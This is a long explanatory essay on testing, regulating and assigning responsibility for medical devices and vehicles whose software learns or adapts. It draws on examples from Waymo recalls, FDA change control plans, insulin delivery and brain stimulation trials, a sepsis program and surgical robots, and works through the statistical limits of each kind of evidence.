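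Waymo began to correct the hand-signal fault in mid-September and finished on 6 November, before the recall became public. American rules let the company change its software without prior approval, so it can repair a dangerous fault within days. They also let it release the August 2025 update without an outside check.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Medical device makers have less freedom to change their products. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA, which can take months. Makers who want to retrain a learned component every year would have to do paperwork almost constantly or leave the program outdated.

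Congress gave the FDA another option in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes when it first applies, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes later without a new application. The agency's guidance for devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. The table applies these parts to an invented insulin program that detects meals the wearer has not reported.

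| Part of the plan | What the maker writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which specific changes it intends to make | Retrain the meal detector once a year on new sensor data, for the same age groups |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release, and which results a new version must reach | Detect at least 90 per cent of test meals with no increase in night-time lows, or keep the old version |
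| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together, and how it will limit the risks | A more sensitive detector may mistake the natural rise in glucose before waking for breakfast, so a cap limits the extra insulin |

The plan helps mainly because the maker must set the pass mark before it knows the result. A company that has spent a year on a new version will be tempted to justify a slightly worse figure, and a limit on file with the FDA makes that harder. The impact assessment also makes the maker consider side effects. If Waymo had needed one for its August 2025 update, it would at least have had to list which parts of the driving software used the predictions.

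A plan covers only changes that the maker can describe in advance and tests it knows to run, so the maker might still not have thought of school buses. A correction for a newly discovered danger will usually fall outside the plan, although the FDA has faster procedures for some urgent safety changes. Makers can also write a plan so broadly that it permits almost anything, so the FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify.

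Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update all of them within two weeks, but people own their insulin pumps and phones, and some postpone updates for months. Several software versions are therefore in use at once, and an adverse event report that omits the version is of little help in judging the latest one.

### What injury reports and recalls can show

Such reports leave many questions unanswered, as the TruDi navigation system for sinus surgery shows. TruDi is not autonomous, because it only shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, the Johnson & Johnson unit that then made TruDi announced that it had added machine learning to the system.

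Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about the first three years of the device's use. After the addition, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly after the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

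Integra LifeSciences, which bought the product in 2024, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and the injuries. It said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

The rate of reports rose about ninefold, from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the risk per operation would not have changed, but the reports do not include the number of operations. Hospitals may also have begun to report more once they heard of problems, and the FDA warns that its reports may be incomplete and are not meant to establish causes.

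The company has said that the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. The system already located the instruments before 2021. The machine learning may therefore have had nothing to do with the alleged errors, or the new software may have disrupted a function that used to work, as Waymo's update did. Engineers cannot tell from the counts which explanation is right. They could learn more by running the stored data from the operations through both the old and the new software and comparing the results with the instruments' true positions on a scan.

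The ninefold rise is still a good reason to investigate, even though it is not proof. Some danger signals begin as unconfirmed reports, and a regulator that waited for certainty would often act too late.

In a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 182 recalls to 60 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which Reuters describes as roughly twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules.

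Early recalls suggest that some makers found defects in use that they could have found in testing. But a recall requires someone to notice and report the defect, so a careful company may have more recalls than a careless one. The average of three recalls per device also does not show how serious each one was, since one may concern a wrong label and another a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, Waymo's six recalls in the table do not show that its robotaxis are more dangerous than those of a competitor with two, particularly if the competitor drives fewer miles or looks less closely for defects.

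### What to record

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if companies recorded four things and gave them to regulators.

| Record | For a robotaxi and school buses | For automated insulin delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Every encounter with a stopped bus, including those without a problem | Every night in automatic mode |
| Near misses | The car starts to move and stops again, or passes when no child is close | A low that the wearer corrected in time |
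| Software version | The release that was driving | The control program, and the sensor's model and batch |
| Site | City, road layout and type of bus | Clinic, age group and the settings in use |

The most important number for judging a fix is how many times each version encountered the situation. Suppose an old version wrongly passed 4 buses and a new one has wrongly passed 1. If the old version met 800 buses and the new one 200, both failed once in 200 encounters, and the fix has made no measurable difference. If the new version met 2,000 buses, the old rate would have produced about ten violations, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 1 in 2,000.

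Engineers can detect a change sooner by counting near misses, because they are more common than violations. Suppose a car starts to move too early at one bus in 20 but commits a violation at only one in 1,000. Engineers then need about 60 encounters without a false start to show that false starts have become rarer, but 3,000 without a violation to show the same for violations. Counting near misses helps only if they have the same cause as the violations. An update could stop the false starts but leave a rarer fault in which the car fails to detect the bus at all.

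Engineers can use the software version and the site to find out what has changed. A rise in every city just after a release suggests a software cause, while a rise in only one city suggests a local one, such as a different stop-arm design or a contractor who marks closures with fewer cones.

Federal crash reports cannot replace such records because companies file them only after a crash. The school-bus violations in Waymo's filing involved no collision, and outsiders learned of them largely because school districts reported them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained video of all six cases in Atlanta. Road crews on a freeway at night have no comparable way to record a car that passes through their cones. A regulator could require companies to report every entry into a closed lane and the number of closures their cars passed. It could keep the details confidential if they reveal too much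 about the business.

Many insulin systems already upload each reading and dose, which is most of the necessary data. But the data can mislead, because people who have trouble with automatic mode tend to switch it off, and their later nights no longer count as exposures. In one study, about a third of the MiniMed 670G's users switched it off within a year. The remaining users are the ones the system suits, so its results can appear to improve from month to month even when the program has not changed. A maker can guard against this by following everyone who started and asking those who stopped why they did.

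## What the limits of understanding mean for personalised medicine

Personalised medicine is treatment fitted to the individual rather than the average person with the same disease. Doctors have always done some of this by judgement, and machines now do part of it. It takes three forms. In *choice*, a doctor or a program picks one of several fixed treatments. In *tuning*, a person adjusts a few numbers in a fixed algorithm, as a clinic does when it enters a correction factor in an insulin pump. In *continued learning*, the algorithm keeps changing its own numbers as it collects data from the patient, without anyone approving each change.

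| Form | What differs between patients | Example | What researchers can test on many patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which treatment they receive | A program that recommends drug doses for sepsis | The treatments and the rule for choosing |
| Tuning | A few numbers that a person sets | Most automated insulin delivery | The algorithm, over a range of settings |
| Continued learning | Numbers that the program goes on changing | A pump that starts from body weight alone | The starting program and its way of learning |

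Continued learning is the hardest to test. If 200 people begin a trial with identical devices, they may finish it with 200 different ones, and each finished device has a record with only one person. The trial measures how well the program learns on average, but a wearer needs to know whether their own copy has learned well. Suppose a program adds 12 percentage points to the time that 90 out of 100 people spend in the target glucose range and takes away 10 points from the other ten. The average gain is

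*0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 10 = 9.8 points*

which looks like a clear success. Drug trials have a version of this problem, because people respond differently to the same tablet, but a learning program may also go wrong after the trial, for example by adapting to a fortnight of flu.

### The strongest success so far

Sue Brown and colleagues published the best-known trial of automated insulin delivery in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. They randomly assigned 112 people with type 1 diabetes at seven American university centres to a closed-loop system called Control-IQ, and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. The participants were aged 14 to 71, and all 168 completed the six-month trial.

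The closed-loop group's average time in the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent of the day, while the control group's stayed at 59 per cent. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gain was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. The closed-loop group's results also varied less from person to person, with the standard deviation falling from 17 to 12 points while the control group's stayed at 14. This suggests that the system helped many of the people who had been doing worst, which the average alone would not show.

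In March 2019, the trial's researchers learned of a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or cause an unintended dose when delivery restarted. They suspended the automatic mode for 33 people, for a median of 14 days, until an update was ready. The error caused no serious harm. The researchers counted the suspended days in the results, so the 11 points reflect any effect of the interruption.

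Later trials agree closely. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, which pools seven randomised trials of the same system, puts the gain at 11.75 points. UVA Health's *UVA-Developed Artificial Pancreas Benefits Both Kids and Adults with Diabetes* reports a gain of 13 points from a combined analysis of three trials with 369 people aged 2 to 72, with similar benefits across ages, ethnic groups and incomes. The university developed the technology, but few medical devices have had their results repeated this often.

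The benefit extends to type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, assigned 319 adults to automated delivery or their usual insulin and gave everyone a glucose sensor. Time in range rose from 48 to 64 per cent with automation and from 51 to 52 per cent without. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten trials with 786 patients and found a larger gain of about 22 percentage points.

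Results are harder to interpret when a trial has no control group. Sequel Med Tech's *Sequel Presents Pivotal Trial of the twiist™ Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2026) describes such a trial, in which 307 adults with type 2 diabetes went from spending 57 per cent of the time in their target glucose range to 73 per cent. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over about three months, fell by 0.7 percentage points. But HbA1c also fell by 0.3 points in the control group that Kudva and colleagues studied, so some of the improvement in Sequel's trial may come from taking part in a trial.

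All this evidence is mainly about tuning and hybrid systems. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a new framework from the charity Breakthrough T1D that defines what a *fully* closed loop must achieve, whatever technology it uses. Engineers have been working on programs that detect meals automatically, but *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of these programs, counts unannounced meals among the most complex remaining problems.

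### What 112 patients cannot rule out

Nobody in the closed-loop group of the 2019 trial had severe hypoglycaemia, a low so bad that the person needs someone else's help. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the highest risk consistent with that result is

*3 ÷ 112 ≈ 2.7 per cent in six months*

The group's 112 half-years add up to 56 patient-years, so the limit is also 3 ÷ 56, or about 5.4 events per 100 patient-years. If 100,000 people used the system, they could have more than 5,000 severe lows a year without contradicting the trial.

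A registry of patients in ordinary care can reveal what a trial of this size misses. In *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*, Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues compared 7,088 people aged 2 to 20 on closed loops with 6,834 who had a pump and sensor but no automatic dosing. They were treated at 250 centres in four European countries. Ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids caused by a lack of insulin.

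| Events per 100 patient-years | Closed loop | No automatic dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 5.59 | 6.63 |
| Coma from low glucose | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1.74 | 0.96 |

The difference in severe low blood sugar could be due to chance. The closed-loop users had fewer comas and spent 64 per cent of their time with blood sugar in the target range, compared with 52 per cent, but they had ketoacidosis almost twice as often.

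At these rates, 56 patient-years would include about one case of ketoacidosis with a closed loop and about half a case without. The 2019 trial did have one case, in the closed-loop group, and UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas system better controls blood glucose levels than current technology* attributes it to a problem with the equipment that carries insulin from the pump. Nobody could have recognised a doubled risk from a single case. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two rates, each group needs roughly

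*patient-years = 7.8 × (rate₁ + rate₂) ÷ (rate₁ − rate₂)²*

With 0.0174 and 0.0096 events per patient-year, that is about 3,500 patient-years per group, or 7,000 people in each half of a six-month trial.

The registry has its own weakness, because doctors and families decided who got a closed loop. Karges and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences, but families who were already struggling may still have been more likely to get one. Automation may also delay the response to a blocked tube, because wearers become used to leaving high readings to the program. The German Center for Diabetes Research's *Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) reports the researchers' advice to teach patients about the risk and to check ketones, which signal it, when control may be failing.

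The extra risk was greatest in young people whose HbA1c was 8.5 per cent or higher. They had 5.25 cases of ketoacidosis per 100 patient-years with a closed loop and 1.53 without. In the 2019 trial, only 6 of the 112 people on the closed loop had started with an HbA1c of 9 per cent or more, so the trial's average was least informative about the people for whom the extra risk later appeared greatest.

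### A pump that starts from body weight

The iLet bionic pancreas comes closer to continued learning. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* describes how the device starts with only the wearer's body weight and then makes all the dose decisions. The wearer announces meals but does not count carbohydrates. According to Children's National, a hospital that took part in the trial, the algorithms adjust doses continually, so clinicians do not need to revise the settings periodically.

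This removes work that many people find hard and could help those who live far from a specialist clinic. It also removes a chance for a clinician to notice a bad setting.

The trial randomly assigned 326 people to the bionic pancreas or standard care for 13 weeks, with two thirds receiving the device. HbA1c ended lower in the device group. Drug Topics' *Improved Glycemic Control, Time in Target Range Found with iLet Bionic Pancreas* gives rates of severe hypoglycaemia of 17.7 per 100 participant-years with the device and 10.8 without, a difference that could easily be chance. These rates correspond to roughly ten events with the device and three without. A rough calculation from those counts puts the true risk with the device anywhere from less than half to about six times the risk under standard care, so the trial doesn't show whether the device makes severe hypoglycaemia more or less likely.

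Severe lows were much rarer in a trial that compared older Medtronic systems with injections. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports 1.82 per 100 patient-years with automation. Differences between trials may come from the patients as much as from the devices, so a maker cannot rely on a low rate from somebody else's study.

### Brain stimulation that follows the patient

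Surgeons can treat Parkinson's disease, which causes slowness, stiffness and tremor, by implanting electrodes that stimulate a small region deep in the brain. Conventional stimulation is constant, but an adaptive stimulator also records brain signals and adjusts the stimulation in response. It usually records beta activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to be stronger when the patient is slow and stiff. The device can either respond quickly when beta activity crosses a single threshold or adjust stimulation over several minutes to keep the activity between two thresholds. Clinicians tune the device by setting these thresholds for each patient.

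Medtronic (2025) announced on 24 February that the FDA had approved its adaptive system. The company said the approval was based on the ADAPT-PD trial, according to Healio's *FDA approves first adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson’s disease* (2025). The trial's main paper, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), came out months later.

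The evidence for adaptive stimulation is much weaker than for insulin delivery. All 68 people who enrolled were already stable on constant stimulation. Those who tolerated both adaptive modes tried each for 30 days in random order, but the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to constant stimulation for comparison. The test for success was that at least half the patients lost no more than two hours a day of "good time", meaning hours with well-controlled symptoms and no troublesome involuntary movements. The researchers chose the two-hour limit after the fact, and a device could pass this test while making most of its users slightly worse. With two thresholds, 91 per cent of patients stayed within the limit, and with one threshold 79 per cent did.

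*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happened to individual patients. With two thresholds, good time rose by an average of 1.4 hours a day, with a standard deviation of 3 hours. If such changes follow a bell curve, about a third of patients should get worse, which is close to the actual result of 22 better and 13 worse. With one threshold, 13 did better and 16 worse. Some of these changes must be noise, since people's symptoms and diaries vary from month to month anyway.

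About 45 per cent of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed fewer good hours with it. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that these patients may have valued steadier symptoms, fewer side effects at certain times of day or a greater feeling of control. This is the kind of semantic gap that Rueß and Burton described. A device that personalised itself to maximise good hours in the diary would have moved some patients off the mode they preferred.

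Beta activity is also a rough guide to symptoms. It explains only about 17 to 20 per cent of the differences in severity between patients, although it may track changes within one patient better than that. Heartbeats and movement can contaminate the recording and trigger or suppress stimulation by mistake, and the built-in safeguards are basic. However, no serious device-related problems occurred during about ten months of follow-up, and 44 of the 45 people who entered that phase stayed on adaptive stimulation. The approval seems reasonable for patients who still have symptoms on constant stimulation and can go back to it, but it does not establish that adaptive stimulation is better, as Koeglsperger and colleagues also say.

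### Learning the best treatment from old records

A program's rule for choosing treatments is hard to judge, even though familiar treatments make such a program look easier to test than one that continues to learn. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the "AI Clinician", a program for patients with sepsis in intensive care. It sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and, for each four-hour period, recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It had learned from about 17,000 hospital stays which choices tended to precede survival. In separate records from many other American hospitals, patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses died least often.

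That result may arise because the patients whose treatment is furthest from the recommendation are the sickest. Doctors often give extreme doses because a patient is already dying. Omer Gottesman and colleagues (2018), who studied this way of evaluating sepsis programs, found that a similar pattern can appear even for a rule that never gives a drug. The records include measurements such as blood pressure, but not everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

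Large collections of records also contain less evidence about a new policy than their size suggests. To know how patients fare under the program's advice, researchers need patients who happened to receive that advice throughout. If doctors agreed with the program half the time and each patient needed ten decisions, the matching share would be

*0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000*

so 17,000 stays would provide about 17 examples. Statistical methods can use partial matches, but they then depend more heavily on assumptions. Gottesman and colleagues set out these problems again in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), and Komorowski was among the co-authors.

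The developers then worked on safety before any wide use. Paul Festor and colleagues (2022), working with researchers from York, where AMLAS originated, defined four kinds of hazardous dosing decision and retrained the program to avoid them. Even before retraining, the program had recommended fewer hazardous decisions of three of these kinds than doctors had made in the old records. Myura Nagendran and colleagues (2024) then gave 19 intensive-care doctors safe and unsafe recommendations in a simulated ward and tracked their eye movements. The doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations, but they paid no more attention to the accompanying explanations, which were meant to help them spot the danger.

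Guangyu Wang and colleagues (2023) used a related method to train a program that recommends insulin doses for people in hospital with type 2 diabetes, and tried it on 16 of them. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L without severe lows. The trial had no control group, and glucose often improves in hospital, so it mainly shows that a larger trial would be reasonable. Glucose responds within hours, so such a program is far easier to correct than one judged by whether patients survive weeks later.

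### Predictions that failed in the next trial

Psychiatrists have long hoped to predict which drug will help which patient. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Adam Chekroud and colleagues trained models to predict who would improve, using data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs in about 1,500 people with schizophrenia. The models did well on new patients from the trial they were trained on, but no better than chance on patients from the other trials. Even when models were trained on four trials together, their predictions for the fifth were still poor.

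The models had probably learned features of each trial that did not carry over to other trials, such as who enrolled and how staff scored symptoms. Epic's sepsis program similarly did worse at a new hospital.

Some later results are better, though for easier tasks. Maike Richter and colleagues (2025) built a model that estimates how severe a person's depression is, and it held up in nine outside groups from research and ordinary care. But it doesn't predict whether a particular drug will help that person. David Benrimoh and colleagues tested treatment selection more directly in a randomised trial of a decision tool for depression. Of the 42 patients whose doctors used the tool, 12 recovered fully, compared with none of the 19 in the comparison group. This is promising, but the numbers are tiny, and the tool also helped doctors follow guidelines and track symptoms, so its predictions may not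 explain the difference.

Given Chekroud's result, it is fair to expect anyone who sells personal prediction to show at least that it succeeds in a separate trial that the developers had no part in choosing. The result does not prove that personal prediction is impossible.

### Eight gallbladders

Surgery is personal in a different way, because every patient's anatomy is a little different and the machine has to adapt to it. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported on SRT-H, a robot program that learned from videos of surgeons. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, the robot completed a sequence of 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders outside a living body, including identifying ducts and arteries, placing clips and cutting. It also coped when the researchers changed its starting position and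 the look of the tissue.

One part of the program produced instructions in ordinary language, such as moving an arm slightly to the left, and another turned them into movements. This let the program correct its own small errors as it worked. The sequence covered only clipping and cutting, one demanding stage of a gallbladder removal.

Eight successes out of eight is an impressive piece of engineering and very little evidence of safety. For so few trials the 3 ÷ *n* shortcut is too rough, but the exact formula gives

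*1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31*

so a robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten could have produced the same record. Surgeons seriously injure the bile duct in roughly three operations in 1,000. To show that a robot does so no more often, researchers would need about 1,000 operations without an injury. The tissue in the experiment also did not bleed, breathe or belong to someone whose condition might suddenly worsen.

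Research since then has concentrated on getting more training data and on narrower tasks. *SurgVIL* (2026) proposes training surgical robots on openly available videos, and *Surgical WAM* (2026) aims to teach them from less data. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates robots on "suture following", in which an assistant manages the thread while the surgeon sews, and concludes that such help is feasible. This kind of help seems the most likely to reach patients soon, because the surgeon is already at the table and can take the thread back. According to a May 2026 review cited by Nordqvist, the more advanced autonomous work on soft tissue is still done in animals or in tissue outside the body.

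### Who answers for a device that learns?

The Royal Academy of Engineering observed in 2009 that unclear responsibility had held back surgical robots that adapt. The surgeon usually answers for what goes wrong in an operation. But if a robot fails because of something it learned from earlier operations, the academy noted, the failure cannot be attributed to any one person, and insurance may be hard to get.

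Seventeen years later, the question is narrower but still open. Surgeons control the instruments on today's commercial robots, so responsibility rests mainly with clinicians and hospitals. Nordqvist reports that a 2026 paper from SAGES, an American society of surgeons, lists clinicians, health systems and AI developers as parties that may share responsibility, and calls for clearer standards on validation, consent and monitoring. The European Union has gone further on compensation. Its new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it was defective.

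It makes sense to hold the manufacturer responsible for what a device learns, because the manufacturer chose how it learns and within what limits. A wearer cannot inspect what the device has learned, and a doctor who cannot review its settings can hardly be blamed for them. Clinicians would still be responsible for giving the device to an unsuitable patient or ignoring its alarms. This division of responsibility works only if the device stores the settings it had at the moment of harm, because they may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

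A robot that stops learning before release is easier to deal with because every hospital has the same version and engineers can rerun it on a recording of an operation.

### Keeping the benefit of adaptation

Engineers can let a device learn but limit how much it can change its settings. For the wearer whose glucose falls by 2 mmol/L for each unit of insulin, a program allowed to change this correction factor by up to 30 per cent could wrongly settle on 1.4. To bring glucose from 12 down to a target of 6 mmol/L, it would then give 6 ÷ 1.4, or about 4.3 units, instead of 3. Glucose would fall to about 3.4 mmol/L, which is too low. With a limit of 15 per cent, the factor could go no lower than 1.7, so the dose would be about 3.5 units and glucose would fall only to about 4.9 mmol/L.

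Limiting how far a device can adapt makes testing manageable, because engineers can test the extremes instead of every version that might result. Five settings, each with a lowest and a highest value, have 2⁵ = 32 extreme combinations. The worst combination may lie between the extremes, so engineers should also test some intermediate values. A maker can also write the limits into a change control plan for the regulator.

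The drawback of such limits is that people whose bodies change a lot, for instance during pregnancy, may need settings outside them. For other patients, even ordinary limits are too wide. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease*, a study towards self-tuning brain stimulators, reports that tremor returned in one of four patients when stimulation dropped towards its permitted minimum. The clinicians had to keep this patient's permitted range small, and the patient finally chose constant stimulation.

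A single-patient trial answers the question that averages leave open. The patient alternates between two treatments in random order, preferably without knowing which is on. If a patient's results vary from one period to the next with a standard deviation *s*, the uncertainty after *k* periods on each treatment is

*standard error = s × √(2 ÷ k)*

Suppose a patient's good time varies between two-week periods with a standard deviation of one hour a day. After one period on each setting, the standard error of the difference between settings is 1.4 hours, so a real benefit of one hour would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. After eight periods on each, the standard error falls to half an hour and the same benefit would be fairly clear, but the trial would have taken 32 weeks.

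In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, eight patients spent two weeks on each kind of stimulation and rated themselves repeatedly at home. Overall well-being improved for the group, but the improvement was significant within only three individual patients. Six chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. The patients knew which kind they were getting, so hope may have raised their ratings. Even so, within-patient results like these are more useful to a patient in the clinic than the average of a large trial.

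Single-patient trials suit brain stimulation because doctors can reverse it quickly, but they can't compare two ways of removing a gallbladder because a patient can't alternate between them. Devices that learn are harder to test this way because what they learn in one period carries over into the next. When MiniMed (2026) compared two glucose sensors in 24 people, each person got a new pump for the second period to erase the algorithm's memory. This made the comparison clean, but in ordinary life a wearer who changes sensors usually keeps the pump and what it has learned. Single-patient trials are also useless for assessing rare harms. To show that they have severe low blood sugar less than once every 20 years, a wearer would have to go 60 years without an episode.

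Patient simulators can partly help with this if engineers fit a virtual patient to one real person. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) did this for 72 people with type 1 diabetes. Every two weeks, their software used each person's virtual patient to look for better insulin settings. Wearers could also replay past days to see what a different choice would have done. Time in the target glucose range rose from 72 to 77 per cent. People can make mistakes in the simulator without harming anyone, but it still cannot account for illness.

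When adjusting insulin, it is sensible to try a new setting on the virtual patient first, then apply it to the real patient within tight limits, and then compare periods with and without it. Clinicians treating sepsis can use only the tight limits, because no simulator of sepsis is good enough to choose the dose and the patient has no second period to compare with the first.

### When waiting costs lives

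These checks take time, and people remain ill in the meantime. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that holding back autonomous systems because they sometimes fail would be counterproductive if they fail less often than people do. One well-documented delay in medicine involved streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the clots behind heart attacks. Joseph Lau and colleagues (1992) combined the results of the streptokinase trials in the order in which they had appeared. By 1973, after eight trials with about 2,400 patients, the evidence that the drug saved lives was already statistically significant. Researchers went on to enrol more than 34,000 more patients, many of whom received no streptokinase, and the estimated benefit hardly changed.

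Relying on a measurement as a substitute for a patient's health can also kill. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were known to precede sudden death. When researchers ran a randomised trial, 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. Beta activity in Parkinson's disease could mislead doctors in the same way, as could time in range in diabetes, to a lesser degree.

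By a rough estimate from the European registry, keeping 100,000 young people off closed-loop insulin systems for a year would cause about 290 more comas from low glucose and prevent about 780 cases of ketoacidosis, if the differences in the registry are really due to the devices. Delay seems indefensible or wise depending on which complication is considered. It would be better to supply the systems with ketone tests and training, starting with the patients whose HbA1c is high, and to keep counting both complications.

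Delay is easier to defend for autonomous surgery, because surgeons already remove gallbladders safely and a cut bile duct cannot be undone. It is harder to defend where patients do badly on the present treatment and can return to it if the new one works poorly. When a health service cannot supply everyone at once, it can choose at random which clinics get the device first. It can then compare them fairly with the clinics still waiting, and nobody waits longer than they would have anyway.
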